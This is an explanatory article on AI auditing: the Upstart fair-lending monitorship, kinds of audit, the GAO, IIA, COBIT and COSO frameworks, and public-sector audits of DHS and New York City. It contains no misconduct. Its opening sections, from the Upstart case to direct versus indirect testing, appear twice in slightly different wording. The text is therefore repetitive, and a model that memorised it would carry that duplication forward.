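# AI auditing frameworks and the risks they are meant to manage

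## What an AI audit is and who carries it out

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria. The auditor then reports a conclusion. Companies commission audits to find faults early, regulators demand them to enforce the law, and outsiders rely on them because they cannot inspect the system themselves. Much of the method comes from financial auditing.

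The case of Upstart, an American lending platform, has all the usual parts of an AI audit. Upstart uses machine learning to predict whether borrowers will default or repay early, drawing on unusual data such as education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a study concluding that applicants from colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. That December, it made an agreement with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as a neutral outside "Auditor" (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

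Upstart was the auditee, the organisation under audit. The people relying on the result included the two advocacy groups, loan applicants, and anyone else who read the public reports. A criterion is a condition that evidence can show to be met or not met. The criterion here, which came from US fair lending law, was that the model should not disadvantage a protected group if a less discriminatory model would serve the lender's legitimate needs. The evidence was Upstart's data, the model's outputs and the auditor's own tests on them. An audit like this offers its readers assurance, meaning justified confidence in the conclusion.

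Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four public reports, found no quantitative evidence that inputs were acting as close stand-ins for race, national origin, sex or age. It did find statistically and practically significant approval gaps for Black applicants, and an alternative model that would probably have narrowed them. Because any estimate of a model's accuracy is uncertain, Relman Colfax thought an alternative should be acceptable if its accuracy was likely to fall within the range of uncertainty around the existing model's. Upstart declined, saying this would reduce accuracy too much. Relman Colfax conceded that a court might favor a stricter test, but warned that lenders will hardly ever adopt an alternative if it has to match the existing model's measured accuracy exactly.

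After three years, with unusually good access, nobody could say whether the model had passed, because part of the criterion was still in dispute. Relman Colfax recorded that Upstart updated the model before the analyses were complete, so the version being tested was no longer in use. Upstart did adopt nearly all the other recommendations, which changed how it tests its models.

### What an audit is not

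A model evaluation measures behaviour. TruthfulQA, for instance, uses 817 questions to give a language model a percentage score for truthfulness. The result becomes audit evidence once someone has decided what score the system needs for a given use and an auditor has checked that the developer ran the test properly. Banks already separate evaluation from auditing. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other US regulators in April 2026, validation staff evaluate whether a model performs as expected. Internal auditors check whether the bank's model risk management is rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, generally without repeating the validation work. The guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

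*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as having to determine an outcome, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. An impact assessment, by contrast, starts from an open question about whom a system might harm and produces a ranked list of risks. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) uses a wider definition, which covers open-ended "risk audits" as well as "compliance audits" against a fixed standard. It includes risk audits because standards for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, had not yet emerged when it was written, and an auditor who checked only compliance would have missed most of what could go wrong. Under this wider definition, a reader told that a system "underwent an audit" does not know whether the system could have failed it.

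Journalists and researchers also test deployed systems from outside, with no privileged access. This can work very well. One such study found that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and according to Mökander and colleagues, the vendors quickly improved their products after the results were published. But outsiders see only what a system does in public. The 2020 study of Upstart's lending was done from outside. Relman Colfax, which had much fuller access to the model and its data, used a different method and took no position on the earlier findings. Lam and colleagues do not call testing without privileged access an audit, but Cen and Alur (2024) do in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, where they class journalists and non-profit groups as "third-party auditors" as long as the organisation under scrutiny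 has not hired them.

### Internal and external audit

An internal audit is done by a team inside the organisation that reports to its board rather than to the managers it checks. An external audit is done by an outside party for the benefit of others. Internal auditors have access to training data, unfinished models and the people who made the decisions, and they can step in before launch. External auditors are more credible but often have less access. Lam and colleagues treat work by hired outsiders as self-assessment rather than external audit unless there are strong safeguards against conflicts of interest.

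The best-known description of an internal AI audit is *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. It sets out five stages that run alongside product development, and illustrates them with an imaginary consultancy and its two clients. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, and the other wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

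The auditors start with scoping. They read the product plan, confirm which of the company's declared principles apply, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. In the mapping stage, they record who built what, interview the engineers, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the foreseeable ways a design can fail. They find that the photo booth excludes people who smile differently, such as some autistic people. A false alarm from the screening tool may break up a family, and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead.

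In the third stage, artifact collection, the auditors gather documents, including a "model card", which describes how the developers built the model and how it performs for different groups, and a "datasheet" for the training data. The booth's datasheet shows that almost 78 per cent of the faces belong to people aged 45 or younger. If documents are missing, the auditors may require the product team to write them or write them themselves. Next, in the testing stage, the auditors give the system inputs chosen to provoke the failures on their list, and rate each risk by likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the principles, agree a repair plan with the engineers, and write a summary report backed by a file of all the documents. The booth might go ahead after retraining on more varied faces, with the smile trigger off by default, while the screening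 tool might never be built.

Raji and colleagues call the process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". They acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit and judge systems against the company's own principles. They also ask how close a system's error rates for different groups need to be, but leave the question open. Much the same unanswered question stopped the parties in the Upstart case.

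Since both clients are invented, the paper also cannot tell us whether the process finds real problems. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, got a little further. They built a process for outside reviewers, partly on the work of Raji's and Lam's teams, and tried it on a document-tagging tool in a large company and a tool for allocating housing assistance in a public agency. It surfaced problems specific to each system, and six experienced practitioners gave broadly favourable views. That is encouraging, but it is two systems, and the people running the trial had designed the process. (They also use "assurance" differently, for a continuing and constructive review of how an organisation builds a system as well as what the system does, and keep "audit" for checks of outcomes, mostly after deployment.)

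### Testing the system or checking the tests

In a direct assessment, the auditor tests the system, as Relman Colfax did with Upstart's model. In an indirect verification, the auditee runs the tests and hands over the evidence, and the auditor judges whether the testing was good enough.

Lam and colleagues base their own procedure on indirect verification. They argue that it is cheaper, especially for an organisation that runs dozens or hundreds of algorithms and already has an internal audit team, and that it is more independent, because auditors who do the testing themselves may lack the distance to judge how rigorous it was. I think the independence argument is limited, since the more obvious danger is that an auditor who sees only what the auditee submits can become a rubber stamp, which Lam and colleagues acknowledge. The Upstart case shows what direct testing can add, because a review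 of the lender's existing files would have revealed a less discriminatory model only if Upstart had already looked for one.

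## What an AI audit is and who carries it out

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria. The auditor then reports a conclusion. Companies commission audits to find faults early, regulators demand them to enforce the law, and outsiders rely on them because they cannot inspect the system themselves. Much of the method comes from financial auditing.

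The audit of a loan-scoring model at Upstart, an American lending platform, has all the usual parts of an AI audit. The model uses machine learning and unusual data, such as education, to predict whether borrowers will default or repay early. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a study concluding that applicants from historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. That December it signed an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil rights organisation, under which the law firm Relman Colfax would test the model as a neutral outside "Auditor".

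Upstart was the auditee, the organisation under audit. The people relying on the result included the two advocacy groups, loan applicants, and anyone else who read the public reports. A criterion is a condition that evidence can show a system meets or fails. The criterion here came from US fair lending law and was that the model should not disadvantage a protected group if a less discriminatory model would serve the lender's legitimate needs. The evidence was Upstart's data, the model's outputs and the auditor's tests on them. Readers hope such an audit will give them assurance, meaning justified confidence in its conclusion.

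Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four public reports, found no quantitative evidence that inputs acted as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. The firm had found statistically and practically significant approval gaps for Black applicants, and an alternative model that would probably have narrowed them, but it and Upstart disagreed about how accurate an alternative had to be. Because any estimate of a model's accuracy is uncertain, Relman Colfax thought an alternative should be acceptable if it was likely to perform within the existing model's range of uncertainty. Upstart declined, saying this would reduce accuracy too much. The firm conceded that a court might prefer a stricter test, but warned that lenders will hardly ever adopt an alternative if it has to match the existing model's measured accuracy exactly.

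After three years of work with unusually good access, there was still no agreement on whether the model had passed, because part of the criterion was in dispute. The version in question had already been replaced, since Relman Colfax recorded that Upstart updated the model before the analyses were complete. The work did change how Upstart tests its models, because the company adopted nearly all the other recommendations.

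### What an audit is not

A model evaluation measures behaviour. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, yields a percentage score for how truthful a language model is. The score becomes audit evidence once someone has decided what score the system needs for a given use and an auditor has checked that the developer ran the test properly. Banks already separate evaluation from auditing. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other US regulators in April 2026, defines validation as evaluating whether a model performs as expected. Internal auditors generally do not repeat that work, but check whether the bank's practices for managing model risk are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies.

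An impact assessment begins with an open question about whom a system might harm and produces a ranked list of risks. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, distinguish audits by their output, which must be an outcome, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, use a wider definition that covers open-ended "risk audits" as well as "compliance audits" against a fixed standard. They include risk audits because standards for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, had yet to emerge when they wrote, so an auditor who checked only compliance would have had little to check against. Under the wider definition, someone who hears that a system "underwent an audit" does not know whether it could have failed.

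Journalists and researchers also test deployed systems from outside, without privileged access, and this can work very well. One such study found that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and according to Mökander and colleagues the vendors quickly improved their products after the results were published. But outsiders see only what a system does in public. The 2020 study of lending was done from outside. Relman Colfax, which had much fuller access to Upstart's model and data, used a different method and took no position on the earlier findings. Lam and colleagues do not call outside testing an audit, but Cen and Alur (2024) do in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They class journalists and non-profit groups as "third-party auditors" so long as the organisation being audited has not hired them.

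### Internal and external audit

In an internal audit, a function inside the organisation does the checking and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. In an external audit, an outside party does the checking for the benefit of others. Insiders can see training data and unfinished models, talk to the people who made the decisions, and step in before launch. Outsiders are more credible but often see less. Lam and colleagues treat an audit by a hired contractor as self-assessment unless there are strong safeguards against conflicts of interest.

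*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020), written mostly by Google staff, gives the fullest early description of an internal AI audit. It sets out five stages that run alongside product development and illustrates them with an imaginary consultancy and its two clients, one wanting a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and the other a tool to screen for child abuse.

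The auditors start with scoping. They read the product plan, confirm which of the company's declared principles apply, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They then move to mapping, where they record who built what, interview the engineers, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing the foreseeable ways a design can fail. They find that the photo booth excludes people who express emotion differently, such as some autistic people. A false alarm from the screening tool may break up a family, and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead.

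In the third stage, artifact collection, the auditors gather documents. These include a "model card", which describes how the developers built the model and how it performs for different groups, and a "datasheet" for the training data. The booth's datasheet shows that almost 78 per cent of the faces belong to people aged 45 or younger. If documents are missing, the auditors may write them or require the product team to do so. In the testing stage, the auditors feed the system inputs chosen to provoke the failures on their list, and rate each risk by likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the principles, agree on a repair plan with the engineers, and write a summary report accompanied by all the supporting documents. The booth might go ahead after retraining on more varied faces, with the smile trigger off by default, while the consultancy might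 drop the screening tool.

Raji and colleagues call the process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they acknowledge its limits. Internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and they judge systems against the company's own principles. Raji and colleagues also ask how close a system's error rates for different groups must be, but they leave the question open. Much the same unanswered question stopped the parties in the Upstart case.

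Imaginary clients are also no evidence that the process finds real problems. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, got a little further. They built a process for outside reviewers, drawing on both Raji's and Lam's work, and tried it on a document-tagging tool in a large company and a tool for allocating housing assistance in a public agency. They report that it surfaced problems specific to each system, and they also interviewed six experts about it. That is encouraging, but it is two systems, and the people running the trial had designed the process. (They use "assurance" differently, for a continuing and constructive review of how an organisation builds a system as well as what the system does, and keep "audit" for checks of outcomes, mostly after deployment.)

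### Testing the system or checking the tests

In a direct assessment, the auditor tests the system, as Relman Colfax did with Upstart's model. In an indirect verification, the auditee runs the tests and gives the evidence to the auditor, who judges whether the testing was adequate.

Lam and colleagues base their own procedure on indirect verification. It is cheaper, especially for an organisation that runs dozens or hundreds of algorithms and already has an internal audit team. They also argue that it is more independent, because auditors who do the testing themselves may be too close to it to judge how rigorous it was. The argument about independence has limits, because an auditor who sees only what the auditee submits can end up approving it without real scrutiny, a danger that Lam and colleagues acknowledge. Direct testing can also find things the auditee never looked for. For example,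 a review of Upstart's existing files would have revealed a less discriminatory model only if Upstart had already searched for one.

### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues propose the "criterion audit", which they define as an independent external evaluation of whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a normative framework, such as a law. The system must satisfy all the criteria, and each criterion must be specific enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence. The criteria and at least some of the results must be made public, and the auditors need standard training and accreditation.

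The audit has five steps. First, the auditor learns how the system works and the context it is used in, usually through a questionnaire or interviews. Second, the auditee submits documents, and the auditor forms a provisional opinion on each criterion. Third, the auditor verifies the evidence, for example by reading communication logs or watching staff rerun a calculation. Fourth, the auditor publishes a report that shows whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome, and the auditor's formal opinion. The auditee may correct factual errors before publication but cannot influence the verdict. Fifth, the system receives a certification that records the outcome.

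Turning a law into audit criteria takes judgement. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the only analysis it explicitly demands is a numerical comparison of how a tool treats different groups. Lam and colleagues added criteria on governance and risk assessment because they believed the numbers can't be trusted unless the auditor knows how carefully the company produced them. One criterion is that the company has a person or team accountable for the risk of unequal impact, and the auditor looks for proof that they can influence changes to the product. That is fairly easy to check, but deciding whether the company should have compared interview rates or hiring rates takes expert opinion. All six authors had ties to BABL AI, a firm that performs these audits, so the procedure has at least been tried with real companies.

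### The organisation, the model and the application

An auditor also has to decide what to audit. Mökander and colleagues divide audits of large language models into three layers. A governance audit covers the developer's procedures, incentives, division of responsibilities, and records of how it built the model. A model audit covers the trained model before anyone adapts it to a particular task, and measures properties such as performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness, and how easily someone can extract the training data. In an application audit, the auditor checks whether a product built on the model has a lawful purpose within the developer's intended uses, then tracks the product's effects on people before and after launch.

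Suppose a bank builds a loan-screening assistant on a language model from an outside developer. Even if the developer passes a governance audit, the model may be poor, because a review of procedures cannot anticipate every risk that emerges once a system is in use. A model auditor can find skewed training data but cannot settle whether the bank's lending is fair, because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the use and the country. Auditing only the assistant is not enough either. The assistant could treat every applicant properly while running on a model that has memorised strangers' personal details, and an auditor needs access to the model and its training data to measure that memorisation.

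Mökander and colleagues therefore want each audit to inform the others. The application auditor checks whether the bank took account of the weaknesses that the model auditor found. Logs from the application go back to the developer, and the governance auditor checks that the developer has a way to use them. Without these links, all three auditors could report no problems and still miss one that falls between their scopes.

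The scheme is a proposal based on earlier research, and it doesn't specify who should do the auditing. It also excludes governance audits of companies that build applications, on the ground that there are too many such companies. This seems too pessimistic, at least where a law singles out one kind of product, since Lam and colleagues' New York criteria cover governance at the company under audit.

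### From guidance to law

Academic work on auditing algorithms began to grow rapidly in 2014. The internal audit profession followed in October 2017, when the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2017) published *Artificial Intelligence*, the first part of its guidance on AI. The institute urged auditors to join AI projects early without taking charge of them, and listed hidden human bias, unreliable data, weak security and a "black box factor" among its concerns.

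The hazards that concern auditors today are closely related to these. Opacity is the difficulty of seeing how or why a system produces its outputs. Drift is change after testing in the data a system receives, in the relationship it learned, or in the system itself. Bias means systematically worse results for some groups of people than for others. AI also creates new ways for confidential data to leak.

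When Raji and colleagues published their internal audit process in 2020, legal duties to audit AI were rare. Cen and Alur list several introduced since then, including New York's hiring law of 2021 and the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. Outside bodies also issue certificates for voluntary standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its use of AI. Other guidance is not binding, such as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced an older text that Lam and colleagues had cited as a source of required internal evaluations. Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for departing from the new guidance, which does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

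Demand for outside auditors is growing faster than agreement on what they should test. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy write that a growing number of American policymakers and companies are calling for independent assessment, but that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed in December 2026 to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The companies' deadline for control standards is in January, after the auditors are due to start.

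## Frameworks written for auditors

An auditor checking an AI system for the first time has to work out what to ask, which documents to request and what counts as an acceptable answer. Public audit offices and professional bodies have published several frameworks to help. They give fairly good guidance on questions and documents but rarely set a standard for acceptable answers, the issue that prevented agreement in the Upstart audit.

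### The GAO framework

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits US federal agencies on behalf of Congress. It wrote *Artificial Intelligence: An Accountability Framework* (2021) for managers in organisations that build, buy or use AI, and for the auditors and outside assessors who check their work. GAO drew on a forum of 23 experts, 34 interviews and 68 publications, and included a practice only if at least two sources had noted its importance. The framework contains 31 "key practices", grouped under the principles of governance, data, performance and monitoring.

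The nine governance practices concern the organisation as well as the system. An auditor checks that the organisation has measurable goals for its AI, clear lines of responsibility, suitable staff and a plan for managing AI risks, and that the system has written specifications and complies with the law. GAO also wants auditors to determine whether the AI does the job better than conventional methods, so an audit could conclude that the organisation should not be using AI at all. Auditors should also separate the risks that AI introduces from those that were there already. A bank, for example, faces financial crime whether or not it uses a fraud model. Organisations that buy AI should write access to the data, models and parameters into the contract, because otherwise the vendor may be able to refuse an auditor access.

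Five of the eight data practices cover the data that developers use to build a model, and the other three cover the data the model receives when it is in use. The auditor asks where the data came from, how developers chose the variables, and whether any of the data is synthetic, meaning artificial but designed to resemble real data. The auditor also looks at security and privacy.

The nine performance practices apply first to each component, such as a single model, and then to the system as a whole, because parts that work separately may not work together. GAO expects the organisation to define reproducible metrics, test for bias, and decide how closely humans should supervise the system based on what is at stake. A doctor using a tool that recommends cancer treatments makes the final decision, whereas some security software finds and patches flaws without anyone approving each step.

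The last five practices cover monitoring. The organisation should decide in advance how much drift it will accept, check the system at sensible intervals, and know when to retire it. In GAO's example, software that detects phishing emails needs more frequent checks than software that recognises objects in images, because phishers change tactics to avoid detection, while objects rarely change their appearance. GAO also expects an organisation to reassess a system before extending it to a new place. A medical tool developed on one hospital's patients, for example, may do worse on another's.

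### From a question to evidence

GAO presents every practice as a list of questions followed by procedures for collecting documents, reviewing them and interviewing people. Practice 2.2, "Assess reliability of data used to develop the models", is a good example.

The auditor starts by asking how accurate, complete and valid the training data are, and how well they represent the people the system serves. The auditor also asks whether the organisation collected more data than it needed and what it did to correct any problems.

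The auditor then collects the organisation's assessments of reliability, its records of corrections, and its provenance records, which trace where each piece of data came from and how it reached its present form. The auditor also obtains samples of the training data and analyses them statistically to verify the organisation's assessment. If an agency reports that 1 per cent of its records lack a date of birth, for example, the auditor can count the missing dates in a sample. Finally, the auditor interviews a broad range of people, including IT staff, lawyers, social scientists and civil liberties advocates. The social scientists and advocates may notice that a group is missing from the data when an engineer would not.

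An auditor who does all this has the organisation's account, an independent check on it, and some explanation of any differences, which together are pretty good evidence. But GAO does not specify how many missing dates of birth would be too many. Many of its questions begin "To what extent", and the organisation chooses its own performance metrics and acceptable range of drift. Most of GAO's questions would need to be more precise before they could be used in the criterion audit that Lam and colleagues proposed. Some vagueness is probably unavoidable in a framework for the whole federal government, since an error rate that is tolerable in one programme could be disastrous in another.

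The framework also predates ChatGPT. None of the 31 practices deals specifically with systems that write text or carry out tasks on a user's behalf, so an auditor of a chatbot would have to adapt them.

### The IIA framework and the Three Lines Model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) writes for auditors who work inside an organisation. The framework it began publishing in 2017 had three components: AI strategy, governance and "the human factor". Under these, its *Global Perspectives and Insights* set out seven elements: cyber resilience, AI competencies, data quality, data architecture and infrastructure, measuring performance, ethics, and the "black box". In August 2023, after ChatGPT's release, *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, also from the IIA, still judged this framework "largely relevant and useful". About a year later, the institute replaced it with a revision that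 has much more on generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code.

The IIA (2024) built the revision around its Three Lines Model, a general scheme for dividing responsibility for risk. The first line is management, which runs an activity and deals with its risks day to day. The second line consists of specialist functions, such as risk management and compliance, that monitor and support the first. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board an independent view of whether the organisation's controls work.

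At the bank with the loan-screening assistant from the previous section, the lending managers and data scientists are the first line, responsible for testing the assistant and restricting who can change it. Compliance staff, in the second line, check its decisions against fair lending law. Internal auditors check that both groups are doing this properly. If the compliance staff never looked at the decisions, the auditors would report this as a finding, even if every decision was fair. The Federal Reserve divides work between validation staff and internal auditors in much the same way.

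The 2024 framework has a domain for governance, one for management (covering the first and second lines) and one for internal audit. Before auditors can apply it, they have to find out where the organisation is using AI. Many organisations have no central management of AI and no agreed definition of it, so the IIA suggests starting with the question "How is AI being used?" Auditors ask the data science team or the IT department first, then follow the answers to other departments. They also help management draw up an inventory that records what each tool is for, who uses it and who oversees it. This can be difficult, and the audits of Homeland Security and New York City both had problems with it.

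Much of the evidence for the management domain would be familiar to any IT auditor. It includes evidence that database administrators who look after the input data cannot alter the algorithm that processes it, that record totals match when data moves between systems, and that contracts with AI suppliers include a right to audit. The framework also lists 16 desirable attributes for AI, including "fair", "explainable" and "accurate", but an auditor would have to turn each attribute into a criterion before testing for it.

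The IIA recommends that organisations consider including internal audit in the team that leads their AI projects, provided this does not compromise the auditors' independence. That independence is difficult to maintain, because the auditors may later have to judge a policy they helped to write.

The IIA's guidance is also unclear about how much confidence a board should take from the result. According to the framework document, AI is so complex and changes so quickly that internal auditors will probably be able to give only limited assurance, but the IIA's web page on the framework "emphasizes reasonable assurance". In auditing, reasonable assurance usually means a high level of confidence, though not certainty, while limited assurance means a lower level that rests on less evidence. The web page may be using the phrase loosely, and the document's more cautious wording looks like the safer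 guide.

The institute has since added four members-only questionnaires to supplement the 2024 framework. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) described them in August 2026 as a recent addition. According to the IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools*, the questionnaires help auditors and others assess the board's oversight of AI, management's handling of AI risks and controls, and whether the internal audit plan covers AI adequately.

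### COBIT, COSO and the European guide

The 2024 framework points to two more general frameworks, COBIT and COSO, for judging an organisation's internal controls. COBIT comes from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, and covers how an organisation governs and manages its technology. An auditor can use it to check whether someone approves changes before they go live, whether departing staff lose their access, and whether suppliers deliver what they promised. AI systems need these controls too. ISACA also offers an AI audit toolkit, a library of controls for auditors to test.

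COSO is a committee of American accounting and auditing bodies. Its framework for enterprise risk management ties risk to strategy. Directors decide how much risk they will accept in pursuit of a goal, and managers assess and respond to risks within that limit. The framework helps an auditor explain to a board why a technical weakness matters. A chatbot that is wrong one time in fifty might be acceptable for questions about opening hours but not for ones about drug doses. COSO's separate framework for internal control has shaped AI auditing indirectly, because GAO adapted it into the federal control standards that GAO's AI framework cites throughout.

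COBIT and COSO's risk framework apply to organisations in general, so they offer little guidance on problems specific to machine learning. For example, change control can catch a developer who alters a model without permission, but it can miss drift, which can ruin a model even when every change has been properly recorded.

A joint guide from 2020, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, deals more directly with the technology. The public audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote it for public auditors, and GAO drew on it in several places, such as its advice to check that developers kept their training data separate from their test data. If the same records are in both, the test results will look better than they should, and the model may do badly on unfamiliar cases. Overcomplicated models are prone to a similar problem, overfitting, in which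 a model learns accidental features of its training data as if they were real patterns.

GAO also cites the guide for the idea of testing accuracy separately for each demographic group, because an average can hide large differences between groups. A model that is right about 950 people out of 1,000 could be right about 873 of the 900 people in a majority group (97 per cent) but only 77 of the 100 in a minority group (77 per cent). An auditor who saw only the overall figure of 95 per cent would miss this gap. Checks of this kind take some statistical skill, and an audit office that lacks it will struggle to use the guide.

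| Framework | Main users | Typical evidence | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO (2021) | Public bodies and their auditors | Plans, data samples, code, test results, interviews | Passing marks; generative AI |
| The IIA (2024) | Internal auditors | Strategy, policies, AI inventory, control records | Passing marks for its 16 attributes |
| COBIT | IT managers and auditors | Records of changes, access and suppliers | Training data and drift |
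| COSO risk framework | Boards, executives and auditors | Risk limits, assessments and responses | Tests of AI models |
| European guide (2020) | Public auditors | Training data, model documents, accuracy by group | Recent generative AI |

### GAO's audit of Homeland Security

GAO applied its own framework in *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* (2024), an audit of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS's public inventory for 2022 listed 21 uses of AI, two of them in cybersecurity, and GAO planned to examine both.

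One of them, Automated Scoring and Feedback, adds a confidence score to reports of cyber threats. In July 2023, about ten months into the audit, staff at the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, told GAO that the tool was not AI. The office that compiled the inventory replied that it had listed the tool because the tool met the broad definition of AI in an executive order. GAO agreed with CISA and criticised the department for not verifying what its agencies submitted. The tool was still in the public inventory that November.

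This left Automated PII Detection. Companies and governments send CISA reports of cyber threats, which CISA shares with others. The tool scans these reports and flags personally identifiable information (PII), such as names and email addresses, so that an analyst can remove any that is unrelated to the threat. GAO applied 11 of its 31 practices, chosen to cover all four principles, suit an early stage of AI adoption and be relevant to this tool. It rated each practice by how many of the key considerations CISA could show it had addressed.

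| Rating | Practices |
|---|---|
| Fully implemented | Stakeholder involvement; technical specifications; legal compliance; human supervision |
| Mostly implemented | Clear goals; documentation of components |
| Partially implemented | Roles and responsibilities; monitoring plan |
| Minimally implemented | Documentation of the whole system's performance |
| Not implemented | Sources of data; reliability of data |

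The middle ratings reflected gaps in CISA's metrics and testing. CISA wanted the tool to protect privacy without slowing down the sharing of threats, but it had metrics for accuracy and none for speed. To document the system's performance, CISA gave GAO five test reports and seven records of changes, but most of the testing concerned the larger threat-sharing system. Only two of the reports related to the tool. One covered the human review step, and the other covered tests of the tool's performance that CISA ran after putting the version into use.

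CISA could provide almost no evidence about the tool's data. Officials thought the developers might have used fabricated names, emails and Social Security numbers, but the people involved had left and the agency kept records for only three years. The officials considered the data adequate but knew of no reliability assessment. Practice 2.2 depends on assessments, provenance records and samples of the training data, which GAO could not get for this tool.

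A senior official said some of the documentation gaps arose because the department had followed its existing acquisition processes, which did not require so much detail. This is a fair point, but it is also a good argument for AI-specific frameworks, because a department can follow its ordinary IT procedures and still be unable to show what data its model was trained on.

DHS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, and GAO's summary page lists every one as implemented between September 2024 and January 2025. CISA now has a dashboard that tracks false detections and the time taken to share a report, written procedures for testing, and a monitoring plan for the tool.

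The remedies for the data problems are less convincing. In response to the recommendation on data sources, CISA produced a document describing how threat reports arrive from outside partners. For reliability, it assessed the tool's results and now regularly tests whether the tool detects sample personal details in various formats. Those tests are useful, arguably more so than the missing paperwork. But GAO doesn't indicate that anyone recovered the original training data, and after so long perhaps nobody could. The recommendation's "Closed – Implemented" status could easily lead a reader to assume that someone had.

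### The audits of New York City

New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audits New York City's agencies as well as the state's. In 2023 his office published an audit of how the city governed its use of AI between January 2019 and November 2022. The auditors examined a sample of agencies, including the police and the departments responsible for schools, buildings and child welfare. They found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches", according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Agencies had to report certain uses of AI each year, but Smart Cities Dive reported that the city had no rules or guidance on how to use AI. The Comptroller's office has separately audited the city's enforcement of its hiring law.

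The Department of Buildings shows why the inventory matters. Its officials told the auditors they had no AI policies because they did not use AI. Yet The Forum, a local newspaper, reported that the department let inspectors in its facade safety programme use AI tools to look for defects, alongside any hands-on inspection the rules required. The inspectors did not have to report whether they had used these tools. The department could truthfully have listed no AI tools of its own while AI was influencing which defects people noticed on tall buildings.

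In a follow-up published on 27 August 2026, the Comptroller's office found that the city's Office of Technology and Innovation had "partially implemented" all three recommendations from 2023, which were to adopt a unified AI framework, identify gaps in policy and set the policies needed for effective governance. The city had written definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to develop a process for assessing risks. But as of April it had no requirements for approving AI tools, no procedures for ensuring data quality or monitoring accuracy and bias, and no complete inventory of AI tools. Agencies reported their own tools, and some of the risk assessments were voluntary.

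The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That is some progress, but a record count doesn't show how many tools the report missed. The City Council has also passed laws requiring a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will evaluate the risks of the city's tools and handle public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall said in the summer that it had budgeted for six posts, but it had announced little else.

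The city's slow response over three years, a long time in AI, points to a weakness in this kind of audit. The Comptroller can publish findings and check on them later, but the city decides how quickly to act. DHS fixed its eight problems within a year, but it had only one tool to deal with, while the city has dozens of agencies.

### Do these frameworks check paperwork or behaviour?

A common complaint about frameworks like these is that an organisation can do well by having the right documents, whatever its AI does. GAO's audit of Homeland Security gives this complaint some support. GAO worked from documents and interviews, and the 11 practices it chose left out those on testing performance, finding bias in a system's results and setting limits on drift.

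Human supervision, for example, received the top rating because CISA had considered how much human involvement the tool needed and had written procedures for it. But CISA had also found that its staff could not keep up with the volume of reports, so it had stopped sending analysts those with only one type of personal information, such as a name. None of the 11 ratings measured how much personal information got through as a result.

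GAO's framework addresses this in the practices that the audit left out. Under practice 3.3, auditors obtain the model and its code and run test cases through the model. They measure its accuracy, its precision (the share of flagged items that are personal information) and its recall (the share of all the personal information that it flags).

The difference can be large. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 threat reports contain personal information, and that a tool flags 90 reports, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 80 out of 90, or 89 per cent, and its recall is 80 per cent. Because it classified 970 of the 1,000 reports correctly, the agency could truthfully describe it as 97 per cent accurate, even though it missed 20 reports containing personal information. An auditor will discover this by running the test cases, but may not by reading a document that cites 97 per cent accuracy.

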